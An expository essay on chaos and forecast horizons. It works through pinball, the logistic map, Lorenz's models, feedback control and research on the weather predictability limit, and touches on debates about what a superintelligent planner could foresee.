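# Limits of prediction in nonlinear systems, and whether a controller needs perfect foresight

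## The question and the terms it needs

In many physical, biological and social systems, such as the weather, a small error in an observer's knowledge of the present grows until a forecast is worthless. Such systems are mostly nonlinear, which means roughly that effects are not proportional to their causes. Chaos theory is the branch of mathematics that studies the most erratic of them. It is less clear what this means for someone who acts on such a system instead of only watching it. The question matters to anyone who designs a controller, whether a thermostat or an economic policy, and it has recently come up in arguments over how much a very capable AI could do.

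Pinball shows why the answer is not obvious. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, worked out that on an idealised table an error the width of an atom spoils any forecast of the ball's path within about a dozen bounces. Yet good players keep a game going for hours. ESPN The Magazine's *The Charmer* (2016), a profile of the champion Robert Gagno, recounts that as a boy of nine he would play one machine all afternoon on a single coin. In Kineticist's *Drew Robishaw Broke the Pinball Playing Record at 48 Hours*, an interview, Robishaw recalls watching the world champion Eric Stone spend "countless hours on just ONE game". A game normally includes several balls, so neither story means that one ball stayed up all afternoon, but the balls plainly outlasted twelve bounces. (Robishaw's own record is weaker evidence than it sounds. Guinness World Records'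 *Longest marathon playing pinball* gives it as 62 hours and 21 minutes, but he played many games in that time, with ten balls to a game and breaks in between.)

As Heninger himself notes, expert pinball players mostly catch the ball on a flipper and aim again, so that each shot starts from a position they know.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether anyone can predict the outcome depends on the system and on how finely someone can measure it. Heninger concludes that no one can predict the outcome of a dozen or more bounces on the idealised pinball table.

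Must a controller predict the outcome to choose well? This question is about the decision, and answering no to the previous question does not settle it. A player who has trapped the ball needs a fair idea of where the next shot will go. Where the ball would be after a minute of free bouncing does not affect the choice, because the player does not intend to let it bounce freely for that long. Heninger's essay moves in one sentence from the claim that nobody can predict the ball to the claim that nobody can plan to play consistently well, and much of the later dispute is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

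Can a probability distribution replace a prediction? A casino cannot predict where the next roulette ball will land, but it can count on its margin over a year of spins because that margin depends only on how often each number comes up.

Engineers have long discussed the difference between knowing what a system will do and controlling it. In *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, Sahai and Mitter quote Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, as saying that "we may control the future but have no knowledge of it".

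### The terms

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that, together with the rules of motion, determine what happens next. For the idealised pinball, these are the ball's position and velocity. The rules of motion are called the *dynamics*. Here, the ball travels in a straight line at constant speed and bounces off each disk at the same angle at which it hit.

Dynamics are *linear* when the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and whatever acts on it, so doubling the cause doubles the effect. At a fixed interest rate, for example, twice the deposit earns twice the interest. All other dynamics are *nonlinear*. A small insect population with plenty of food may double in a year, while one that starts ten times larger may strip its food supply and crash. Nonlinear motion can be regular, as a pendulum's is. *Chaos* is the special case in which the motion is deterministic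 and stays within bounds, but nearby states separate exponentially on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the motion is aperiodic, meaning it never settles into a repeating cycle.

A *controller* is anything that observes a system and chooses actions to steer it, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a central bank. A *world model* is the part of a controller that computes what would follow from an action. A driver who brakes for a red light has one that is good enough to judge how far the car will roll. Some controllers have no world model. A simple thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, without predicting how the room's temperature will change.

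The *horizon* is how far ahead a forecast or plan reaches. Gagno told ESPN The Magazine that the pinball player Keith Elwin seems to read the ball five seconds ahead. If so, Elwin's horizon is five seconds. A *rollout* is one simulated future, which a controller produces by running its model forward under chosen actions. A chess program makes one rollout when it plays out a single line of moves and replies to the end.

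A *point forecast* gives a single outcome, for example that tomorrow's high will be 21 degrees. A *probabilistic forecast* gives each possible outcome a probability, for example a 70 per cent chance of rain. One way to get the probabilities is to make a hundred rollouts from slightly different starting states and count how many produce rain. Such a set of rollouts is called an *ensemble*.

*Open-loop control* means carrying out a plan without measuring the state again. For example, a toaster heats for two minutes whether the bread was frozen or fresh. *Feedback control*, or closed-loop control, means measuring the state repeatedly and choosing each action from the latest measurement, as a cyclist does to stay upright.

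The last term concerns what it is to choose well. Suppose the controller can attach a number, a utility, to how good each outcome would be. The *expected utility* of an action is then the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, given the action] × [utility of the outcome]

Suppose a pinball player can take a safe ramp shot, worth one million points, that succeeds nine times in ten, or try for a jackpot of two million that succeeds four times in ten. If only the points from this shot count, the safe shot is better, because it averages 0.9 million points against 0.8 million for the jackpot. (Real players also have to consider the risk of losing the ball. Commentators at a 2014 final remarked that Gagno would give up opportunities to keep control.) The safe shot is a good choice even if it happens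 to miss. The calculation uses probabilities and doesn't predict whether either shot will succeed, so it matters a great deal whether a controller in an unpredictable system can still get the probabilities about right.

### Two worked examples

Two very small systems are enough to show most of the arithmetic. One is the *logistic map*:

x(t+1) = r x(t) (1 − x(t))

May (1976), in *Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics*, called this "arguably the simplest nonlinear difference equation". A difference equation is a rule that gives the next value from the present one. May was an ecologist, and he had in mind creatures such as insects that breed once a season and whose generations do not overlap. The variable x is the population size on a scale from 0 to 1. The number r sets how fast a small population grows, and the factor (1 − x) slows growth as crowding increases.

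With r = 2 and a starting value of x = 0.3, the next values are 0.42, 0.487 and 0.4997, and the population is already settling at one half. May shows that for any r between 1 and 3 the population settles at 1 − 1/r. With r = 4 and the same start, the values are 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088, 0.321, and they continue without settling. The rule is chaotic at r = 4, even though it involves no chance. May comments that near this setting the series is not very different from a run of coin flips, and that long-term prediction is impossible even for someone who knows every parameter exactly.

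The long-run frequencies can still be calculated. At r = 4, May gives the density of the values as proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)), which is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle. The population therefore spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1, but only about 6 per cent in the equally wide band from 0.45 to 0.55. It is possible to predict how often the population will be close to extinction over many years without being able to predict whether it will be large or small in the hundredth year.

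Nobody is steering the logistic map as written. The other example, the *doubling system*, has a controller in it:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with w(t) never larger than e in either direction

Here x is the distance from where the controller wants the system to be, u is the controller's action, and w is a disturbance that the controller cannot foresee. A broom balanced on the palm of a hand behaves similarly, falling faster the further it leans. Sahai and Mitter study the general form, with any factor above 1 in place of the 2. They assume only a known bound on the disturbance, and their controller has to cope with every sequence of disturbances within that bound. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) treats the continuous-time case and does not assume even a known bound.

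In the doubling system, errors multiply at every step, which is also what makes chaotic systems hard to forecast, and the system is simple enough to work out by hand. It is linear, however, and it is not chaotic, because x grows forever when nobody acts on it instead of staying within bounds.

Suppose x starts at 1, e is 0.1, and the disturbance is +0.1 at every step. The open-loop controller in the table is given the exact starting state and plans for no disturbance, so it applies u = −2 once and u = 0 after that. The feedback controller measures x at each step and sets u = −2x.

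| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.7 | 17.5 |
| Open-loop | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Feedback | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both controllers had equally little information about the disturbance. By the fourth step, the open-loop plan has left the system further from its target than it was at the start, while under feedback the error has never grown beyond one step's disturbance. The comparison favors feedback because this controller measures perfectly, acts without delay and has no limit on how hard it can push, and few real controllers meet any of these conditions.

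### Three views, and where they part

One view is that unpredictability limits every controller. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos amplifies errors that no measurement can remove, so there are some outcomes that no intelligence can forecast. It also argues that intelligence is much less useful to a planner who cannot forecast.

A rival view is that feedback makes long forecasts unnecessary, because a controller that measures often and corrects promptly only has to predict as far ahead as its next few corrections. It can also keep the system in states where its actions still work. A reader on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, said expert pinball players do this.

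Another view is that a controller can use sampled simulations instead of exact prediction. It runs many rollouts for each available action and takes the action that does best on average. No single rollout has to match what will happen, as long as good and bad results occur in about the right proportions.

These positions are closer than they sound. Heninger and Johnson grant that we can predict the statistics of a relatively simple chaotic system even when we can't predict its particular course, and that sampling from those statistics is fairly easy. Few engineers would claim that feedback can make up for measurements that reach the controller too late. The disagreement is over four narrower points.

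How much foresight a controller needs depends partly on how far ahead it has to predict. A cyclist can correct a wobble within a second, so a short horizon is enough. A government deciding where to build a dam needs a longer one because it cannot move the dam the following year, and frequent measurement is not much help with an irreversible action.

Another question is how much of the world a controller's model must contain. A simple thermostat has no model, and a pinball player can do well with a good sense of the flippers and ramps and only a vague sense of the bumpers. It is debatable whether a controller can also leave out the chaotic parts in harder tasks, or whether those parts sometimes decide the result.

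The views also differ on when simulations mislead. A hundred rollouts from a faulty model can give similar results and all be wrong. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time or depend on how the system started, so even the proportions of outcomes can't be predicted.

The last question is whether a controller must know the distant consequences of its actions. Feedback works by correction, and nobody will be there to correct what an action does three centuries from now. If those effects help determine whether the action was good, either the controller needs some estimate of them or there must be a reason why not knowing them doesn't change how the options rank.

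## Why small errors put a time limit on prediction

According to Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty*, a short history of the field, physicists until the 19th century tacitly assumed that rough knowledge of the present would give rough knowledge of the future. The motion of the planets gave them little reason to doubt it. The assumption fails in a chaotic system because the error in a forecast grows exponentially.

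### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster's starting value is wrong by a small amount d. If the error grows at a constant exponential rate λ, then after a time t it has become

error(t) = d × exp(λt)

The rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average exponential rate at which a very small error grows. Now let D be the largest error that the forecaster can put up with. The forecast stays useful until a time T at which d × exp(λT) = D. Dividing both sides by d and taking logarithms gives

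T = (1/λ) × ln(D/d)

The quantity 1/λ is the *Lyapunov time*. A system with a short Lyapunov time is hard to forecast, and careful measurement helps only a little because d is inside a logarithm. If an instrument becomes ten times more accurate, ln(D/d) increases by ln 10, so the forecast lasts another 2.3 Lyapunov times. The ninth tenfold improvement adds as much time as the first, but will usually cost far more. Accepting a less exact forecast also helps only a little, because D is inside the same logarithm.

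In the logistic map at r = 4, for example, errors double at each step on average, so λ = ln 2. Thirty-three doublings multiply an error of 10^-10 in the starting population by about 8.6 billion, making it nearly as large as the whole range from 0 to 1. Measuring the starting population a million times more precisely adds only about 20 steps, because 2^20 is about a million. Forecasting a thousand steps would require knowing the starting population to about 300 decimal places.

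A larger error makes the process easier to follow. Here are two populations that begin 0.0001 apart:

| Step | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 0.3000 | 0.088 | 0.448 | 0.043 | 0.554 | 0.046 |
| Second population | 0.3001 | 0.086 | 0.475 | 0.010 | 0.147 | 1.000 |
| Gap | 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

According to the formula, the forecast should fail after about 13 steps, and at step 14 one population is close to extinction while the other is as large as it can be. But the gap grows unevenly. At step 9 it shrinks to less than 0.01, because both populations have just passed near one half, where the curve 4x(1 − x) is almost flat and different inputs give similar outputs. The Lyapunov exponent is an average over stretches where the gap grows and stretches where it shrinks.

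A change of variable shows why the average is exactly a doubling. Write x = sin²(πy/2), with y between 0 and 1. The logistic rule then becomes a much plainer one:

y(t+1) = 2y(t) if y(t) is below one half, and 2 − 2y(t) otherwise

The graph of the tent map has a slope of 2 on one side and −2 on the other, so each step exactly doubles a small error in y.

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula strictly holds only while both d and D are very small. This restriction matters a great deal for the weather, but hardly matters for a system with a single characteristic size, such as the logistic map, because the error there grows exponentially almost until it is as large as the system.

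### Twelve bounces

The same pattern appears in Heninger's pinball calculation, where an atom-sized error spoils the forecast within about a dozen bounces. Two balls travel on parallel paths, a distance d apart, toward a round disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, they hit it at angles that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference, so the balls leave in directions at least 2d/R apart. If the next disk is a distance L away, they are at least 2Ld/R apart when they reach it. Heninger takes R as 2 centimetres and L as 5 centimetres, so the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

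If two balls start an atom's width apart, about 10^-10 metres, twelve bounces multiply the gap by 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the disk in the centre while the other missed it. If the starting position were measured to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the forecast would last about six bounces. Real forecasts would fail a little sooner, because Heninger leaves out any error in the ball's speed or direction, and glancing hits spread the paths by more than a factor of five.

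Heninger also treats the width of an atom as the smallest uncertainty in position that any technology could achieve, arguing that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle becomes relevant at that size. The principle forbids exact knowledge of both position and momentum. This limit is too high for a steel pinball, which weighs about 80 grams, because the principle matters less for heavier objects. A standard estimate puts the unavoidable uncertainty in the ball's position, over the time between two bounces, at roughly 10^-17 metres. The ball's path could then be predicted for about 22 bounces instead of 12, although air molecules and vibrations in the table would probably spoil the forecast earlier. Because a ten-millionfold gain in precision adds only ten bounces, the correction does little to weaken Heninger's broader point.

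### Lorenz's three equations

The idea that small causes can upset a forecast is older than chaos theory. In *Early chaos theory* (2014), Ruelle objects to crediting it to a single meteorologist and notes that scientists such as Henri Poincaré understood exponential error growth more than a century ago. W. S. Franklin wrote in an 1898 book review that a grasshopper's flight in Montana might turn a storm aside from Philadelphia to New York. His remark appears in *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

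The meteorologist was Edward Lorenz. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, supplied a very simple example and a general argument. The example describes a layer of fluid that is warm below and cool above, so that it turns over in rolls:

dX/dt = 10(Y − X)
dY/dt = X(28 − Z) − Y
dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The equations contain no randomness, and nothing outside the fluid varies. Yet when Lorenz ran them on a computer, the fluid circulated one way for a while with growing swings in strength, then reversed, and kept reversing at irregular intervals.

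Lorenz then plotted each peak value of Z against the next. The points fell on a single curve with a sharp top, so someone could have used it to forecast the next peak without ever seeing the equations. He idealised the curve as the tent rule given above for the logistic map. Under this rule, an error of size ε grows to 2^k × ε after k peaks.

Lorenz's general argument does not depend on these equations. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then follow nearly the same path as before and keep repeating itself. So in a system that never settles into repetition, small differences must grow. The atmosphere appears to be such a system, and he concluded that forecasting its sufficiently distant future is "impossible by any method, unless the present conditions are known exactly".

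He did not claim to know how distant that was, and said it could be a few days or a few centuries. One way to find out was to run a realistic model twice from nearly the same start and see how soon the runs diverged. The other was to wait until the real atmosphere returned to a state that observers could not distinguish from an earlier one, and see how soon the weather diverged from what had followed the first time.

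The lecture notes *Classical and Quantum Chaos from Foundations to Holography* (2026) recount that Lorenz's own image was a sea gull, and that the butterfly came later. Philip Merilees, who convened a conference session, made up the famous title about a butterfly in Brazil and a tornado in Texas while Lorenz was abroad.

### When better instruments stop helping

In the 1963 model, a better measurement always lets us predict somewhat further ahead. Lorenz's 1972 talk with the butterfly title was about a worse problem, which Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, traces to a technical paper from 1969. In that paper, Lorenz proposed that in some fluids, two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a fixed time, and that making the initial error smaller does not lengthen that time.

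Small errors limit how far ahead the weather can be predicted because the atmosphere contains eddies of many sizes, and small eddies change faster than large ones. Lorenz said in the talk that errors in forecasting a cyclone double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in turbulence smaller than a cloud double faster still. Because all these motions affect one another, an unobserved error in the smallest eddies soon ruins the forecast for those eddies, then for eddies twice as large, and so on up to the cyclone.

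A rough calculation shows how long the climb takes. In turbulence, energy passes from large eddies to smaller ones at a steady rate. Valadão and colleagues use this to obtain the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov's standard estimate that air speed in an eddy is proportional to the cube root of the eddy's size. The turnover time, roughly how long the air takes to cross the eddy, is size divided by speed, so it is proportional to size^(2/3). Halving the size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63.

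Suppose an error needs about one turnover time to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as large. If the largest eddies have turnover time T₀, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies reaches the top and spoils the largest ones after

T₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.16 + ...) = T₀ / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 T₀

The series has infinitely many terms but a finite sum, and the first five terms come to 2.4. A forecaster who already observes every eddy perfectly down to one sixteenth the size of the largest can therefore gain at most another 0.3 T₀ by observing all the smaller ones perfectly too.

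Palmer illustrates this with weather models, which divide the air into boxes and treat the air in each box as uniform. If a model with perfect data gives good forecasts for seven days, and errors at each newly resolved scale grow twice as fast as at the scale above, then halving the box size adds three and a half days. Halving it again adds one and three quarters, and no number of halvings extends the forecast past 14 days. The real gain from each halving depends on the turbulence, so the 14-day limit only illustrates the arithmetic. In his 1969 paper, Lorenz estimated limits of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

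*The real butterfly effect* (Palmer, Döring and Seregin, 2014) gave this finite barrier its name, to distinguish it from the ordinary sensitivity of the 1963 model. The barrier is compatible with the horizon formula, in which a small enough d makes T as long as anyone likes, because exponential growth at the rate λ applies only to errors smaller than the smallest eddies, and those eddies are extremely fast. By the estimates of Valadão and colleagues, for ordinary wind over a distance of about a kilometre, the Lyapunov time is some 30,000 times shorter than the turnover time of the large eddies. Extending a prediction by a single large turnover time in this regime would require reducing the initial error by a factor of 1 followed by more than 13,000 zeros. The random motion of the air molecules disturbs the flow by far more than an error that small. Because the Lyapunov exponent describes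 the growth of only these tiny errors, it is a bad guide to ordinary weather forecasts, which stay useful for much longer than a fraction of a second.

How sure is the result? Nobody has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have this property. Palmer notes that the question is close to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. The simulations and forecast records that Palmer, Döring and Seregin reviewed suggest that the effect is real for errors much smaller than a weather system but still much larger than the scale at which viscosity smooths the air. They also find that it comes and goes. More recently, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, looked at what happens in two physics-based atmospheric models as the initial differences get smaller. The smallest differences grew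 by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so that shrinking them brought less and less benefit. (Weather models that learn from data mostly fail to show this rapid growth.)

Whether prediction has a finite time limit also depends on how steeply the turbulence's energy falls off towards smaller eddies. Meteorologists describe this steepness with an exponent p, which is 5/3 in Kolmogorov's theory. ECMWF's slides give p below 3 as the condition for a finite limit. At p = 3, eddies of all sizes have the same turnover time, so every term in the series is equal and the sum grows without limit. This dependence on p is behind the main objection to Lorenz's 1969 model, which is described in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*. Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a 5/3 spectrum. The generalised model still gives a finite limit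 for a flow with p = 5/3, but it gives unlimited predictability for two-dimensional flow with p = 3.

Two other objections are more practical. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a real butterfly could not cause a tornado, because friction between molecules would damp out such a small movement. They may well be right, but the limit on forecasting requires only some unobserved small motion, and the heat of the air supplies that everywhere. Durran and Gingrich (2014) raise a doubt that matters more to forecasters. In simulations of two winter storms, the initial errors were greatest in the longest waves, which suggests that many regional forecasts fail because of errors in the large patterns rather than errors that spread from the smallest eddies. If so, measuring the large patterns better can still improve forecasts, though not indefinitely.

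### Errors in the data, the model and the computation

So far, we have assumed that the forecaster has the right rules and only the starting state is wrong, which is called *initial-condition error*. *Model error* is error in the rules themselves, and it has nearly the same effect in a system that doubles errors. Suppose the starting state is exact but the model adds a new error of size m at each step, always in the same direction. The total error is m after one step, 3m after two, 7m after three, and (2^t − 1) × m after t steps. With an error of 10^-10 per step, the forecast therefore fails after about 33 steps, just as it does when the model is perfect but the starting state is off by 10^-10.

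A forecaster therefore gains little by improving whichever is already better, the model or the estimate of the initial state. People have disagreed about which is better for weather, and the answer can depend on how they measure forecast error. Orrell (2002) argued in *Role of the metric in forecast error growth* that model error was the main source of forecast inaccuracy when errors were measured in total energy, even though other measures had shown small initial errors doubling in a day and a half or less.

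A forecaster with perfect data and perfect rules would still have to calculate the forecast. In the logistic map, each step uses up about one binary digit of the starting value. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps 53 binary digits, so a computed path diverges from the true one after about fifty steps. Lorenz noted in 1963 that a program that stores numbers with a fixed number of digits has only finitely many states available, so it must eventually repeat itself even when the true solution never does. His remedy was to carry more digits as the calculation went on. Long forecasts then take more computation, but they remain possible. The mathematician Roger Penrose, quoted in Palmer's *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, likewise counts normal chaotic systems as computable.

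Some systems have limits on prediction that exact measurement cannot remove. Cristopher Moore showed in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) that a particle moving in three dimensions can act as a general-purpose computer. The digits of its position serve as the computer's memory, and the forces on it make each round of its motion carry out one step of a program. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no general method can tell whether such a particle will ever enter the region that corresponds to stopping, even if its starting position is known exactly.

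This is a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos, but it should matter less for control. The undecidable question is whether something will *ever* happen. We can still find out where the particle will be after a thousand rounds by following it for that long. The construction also stores unlimited information in the digits of a single position, and in a real machine a little noise would wipe out all but the first few digits.

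### What can still be predicted

Long-run frequencies often survive. For the logistic map at r = 4, the tent rule gives them exactly. Each value of y can come from two earlier values, one in each half of the range, and the rule stretches each half to twice its length. If the values of y are spread evenly at one step, they are therefore spread evenly at the next. Translating back to the population x gives the density

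1 / (π√(x(1 − x)))

The factor 1/π, which turns May's proportionality into an equation, makes the probabilities add up to one. The share of time the population spends below any level x is (2/π) × arcsin(√x). For a level of 0.01, the share is 6.4 per cent, or about one year in sixteen. A manager could use that figure to decide how much seed stock to keep in reserve. The figure holds for almost every starting value, but the exceptions include 0.75, where the population would stay forever if nothing disturbed it.

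Lorenz observed in 1963 that the statistics of a turbulent fluid often behave regularly even when the details do not. He added that statistics are not always enough, because short-range weather forecasters have to predict individual cyclones and anticyclones.

Conserved quantities also remain predictable. After a hundred bounces on Heninger's idealised table, the ball could be almost anywhere, but it is still moving at exactly its starting speed because there is no friction. Few real systems conserve energy this exactly. In Lorenz's convection model, heat adds energy and friction removes it, so the total changes. But Lorenz showed that every path ends up inside a bounded region, so a forecaster can rule out anything outside it, however far ahead the forecast is.

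The most useful exception for a controller may be the slow parts of a system that is chaotic elsewhere. Boffetta, Paladin and Vulpiani (1995), in *Strong Chaos without Butterfly Effect in Dynamical Systems with Feedback*, take the example of an asteroid that moves erratically under the pull of the Sun and Jupiter. The asteroid pulls back on Jupiter very slightly, so strictly speaking its chaos infects Jupiter too, and the Lyapunov exponent of the whole system is large. Yet Jupiter remains predictable for a very long time. (The "feedback" in their title is this backward pull and has nothing to do with feedback control.)

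A small model with two parts shows why. One part, the driver, rotates by a fixed angle at each step. The other is the logistic map at r = 4, which gives the driver a push of relative strength 10^-5 each time. The forecast starts with the driver's exact state but an error of 10^-10 in the logistic map's state. At first both errors grow exponentially. After about 33 steps the logistic forecast is useless, but its error can't get any larger, and the driver's error is still only about 10^-5. From then on, the difference between the true and forecast pushes behaves like random noise and partly cancels out. The driver's error therefore grows only as the square root of time, roughly 10^-5 × √t, and takes about a million steps to reach 0.01.

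Boffetta and colleagues found much the same in a simulation of three whirlpools in a disk of fluid, two strong and one a million times weaker. The forecast for the weak whirlpool was worthless after about 300 units of time. The error in the strong pair also grew exponentially at first, but later grew slightly slower than linearly with time. At the reported rate, it would take about 35,000 units to reach one hundredth of the disk's radius.

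## How far real systems have been predicted

A forecast of a chaotic system must eventually fail, but for most systems only experience can show when. Weather provides by far the best evidence, because forecasters predict it every day and know within two weeks how well they did.

### Ten days of useful forecasts

Meteorologists usually score a global forecast by how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height is typically about five and a half kilometres, and a map of it shows the large highs and lows that steer the weather below. The score is the correlation between the predicted and observed departures of this height from its seasonal average. A perfect forecast scores 1, and by convention a forecast is considered useful if it scores at least 0.6.

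By this measure, the best physics-based model, run by ECMWF, gave useful forecasts up to about ten days ahead in 2018, according to *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* by Zhang, Sun and colleagues. Thirty years earlier, the limit was seven days. Hurricane forecasts improved even faster. Five-day track forecasts for Atlantic storms had a smaller average error in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

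Much of the progress since then has come from learned models such as Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, and Google DeepMind's GraphCast. These are neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that learned models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures and need far less computing. But better accuracy hasn't necessarily made forecasts useful further ahead. In the group's tests, Pangu-Weather's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days.

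### Where the two-week estimate comes from

To estimate how far ahead weather could ever be forecast, Zhang and colleagues compared runs of ECMWF's model. They chose six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016, and ran the model ten times from each. The starting states for each date differed by about as much as the uncertainty in real measurements. After 10 to 12 days, the runs had become as different as they could get. When the starting differences were ten times smaller, the runs took 14 to 15 days to become that different.

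One of these runs, a 15-day forecast for early January 2016, started from almost the same state as the main run. It predicted that northern Europe would be slightly warm and most of the United States extremely cold. In fact, northern Europe was unusually cold and most of the United States was near normal.

Would still better measurements help? Zhang and colleagues fitted the growth of the error with a simple equation, in which ε is the error as a share of its maximum:

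dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

The term αε produces exponential growth, and the factor (1 − ε) stops it when the error reaches its ceiling. The constant β is the error that thunderstorms and other small motions feed into larger weather patterns. If β were zero, every tenfold improvement in the data would add the same number of days to the forecast, as in the horizon formula. Because β is above zero, the error grows immediately, even from a perfect starting state. When Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of one part in ten billion into the fitted equation, the curve was almost the same as for their improved data. They conclude that any further gain might amount to hours or even minutes.

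The limit is much shorter for small weather systems. In the same runs, forecasts lost all skill within three days for patterns smaller than 200 kilometres, and within ten days for patterns smaller than 1,000 kilometres. For large patterns, Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's errors in the starting state would add about two days of useful forecasts.

A US model with a much finer grid gave similar results over ten days, although Zhang and colleagues could run only one pair of simulations with it. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the method, partly because of model error. Sun (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that model error does not apply to the intrinsic limit. That is true by definition, because the intrinsic limit is how far ahead a perfect model could forecast. But Zhang and colleagues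 had to measure it with imperfect models, and their estimate will be wrong if small errors grow at a different rate in the real atmosphere. They suspect two weeks is somewhat optimistic, because better models will probably show small errors growing even faster.

### Thirty days, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the limit may be about twice as long. They ran a GraphCast forecast from a date in 2020 and compared it with ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. GraphCast is a neural network, so a computer can work out how each number in the starting state affected the error. They changed all the numbers slightly to reduce the error, ran the forecast again, and repeated this hundreds of times. They fitted two days of weather at first, then lengthened the period three days at a time.

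They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year, and fitted 14 days of weather each time. The squared error at ten days fell by 86 per cent on average and by at least 77 per cent in every case. For 61 of the dates they also fitted 32 days. These runs scored above 0.6 for 27.5 days and were still measurably better than the uncorrected ones at day 33.

These runs were not forecasts in the usual sense, because Vonich and Hakim had to know the weather for the rest of March to correct the starting state for 1 March. They say that finding such starting states in real time is a problem for future research. Nearly all of the improvement depends on tailoring the correction to the particular date. When they instead added the average of all 732 corrections to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2 per cent.

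They argue that the result still matters because, if small errors really imposed a two-week limit, no starting state should give a good forecast for a month. The logistic map shows why this inference isn't safe. At r = 4, if we write H when the population is above one half and L when it is below, then some starting value produces any given sequence of Hs and Ls, however long. So if someone tosses a coin fifty times, anyone who knows the results can find a starting population that matches all fifty, but this doesn't make the coin predictable.

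GraphCast had a harder task than matching coin tosses, because its starting state contains only 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the month of weather it had to match, and the corrections to that state were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. The fit would be hard to explain if GraphCast had not captured a good deal about how weather develops. However, matching more weather took more digits, just as matching fifty coin tosses takes a starting value with about fifty binary digits. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days with 32-bit numbers because longer periods required ever finer adjustments, and they needed 64-bit numbers to go further.

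A corrected starting state could be a better picture of the atmosphere, or it could just compensate for GraphCast's mistakes. To find out which, the researchers gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather. Its average error fell most on day four, by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast on the same day. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The test was slightly unfair because GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart, and Pangu-Weather can use only one of them.

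In a November 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim kept the starting state fixed and instead adjusted GraphCast itself to fit the next ten days, separately for each of 36 dates in 2017. Correcting the starting state reduced the error over the ten days by 79 per cent, correcting the model by 76 per cent, and correcting both by 80 per cent. Even a model correction with 1,536 adjustable numbers, equal to 0.004 per cent of GraphCast's parameters, cut the error on day ten by 71 per cent. A close fit therefore doesn't show whether the original forecast failed because of initial-condition error or model error.

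They then tested changes to the starting state on Pangu-Weather too, and accepted a change only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If it improved only GraphCast's forecasts, they adjusted GraphCast instead. The table gives the average reduction in error over ten days from the corrected starting states alone.

| | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Without the referee | 79% | 14% |
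| With the referee | 31% | 21% |

The corrections that passed the test improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts more than the original ones had, so some of them probably describe the atmosphere better. But most of GraphCast's improvement disappeared under the test. The remaining improvement may also be overstated, because both networks learned from ERA5 and may share errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day fits are evidence of a longer prediction limit.

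### Why learned models may forecast better by leaving things out

Learned weather models mostly lack the "real butterfly effect", in which the tiniest errors grow very rapidly at first, but they are still chaotic. Vonich and Hakim found that a small difference between two GraphCast runs doubles about once a day.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the missing effect and the good forecasts to coarse training data, which leave out small, fast motions. A network trained on such data can learn how thunderstorms usually affect larger weather patterns without simulating any particular storm, so it avoids the errors that would come from putting a storm in slightly the wrong place.

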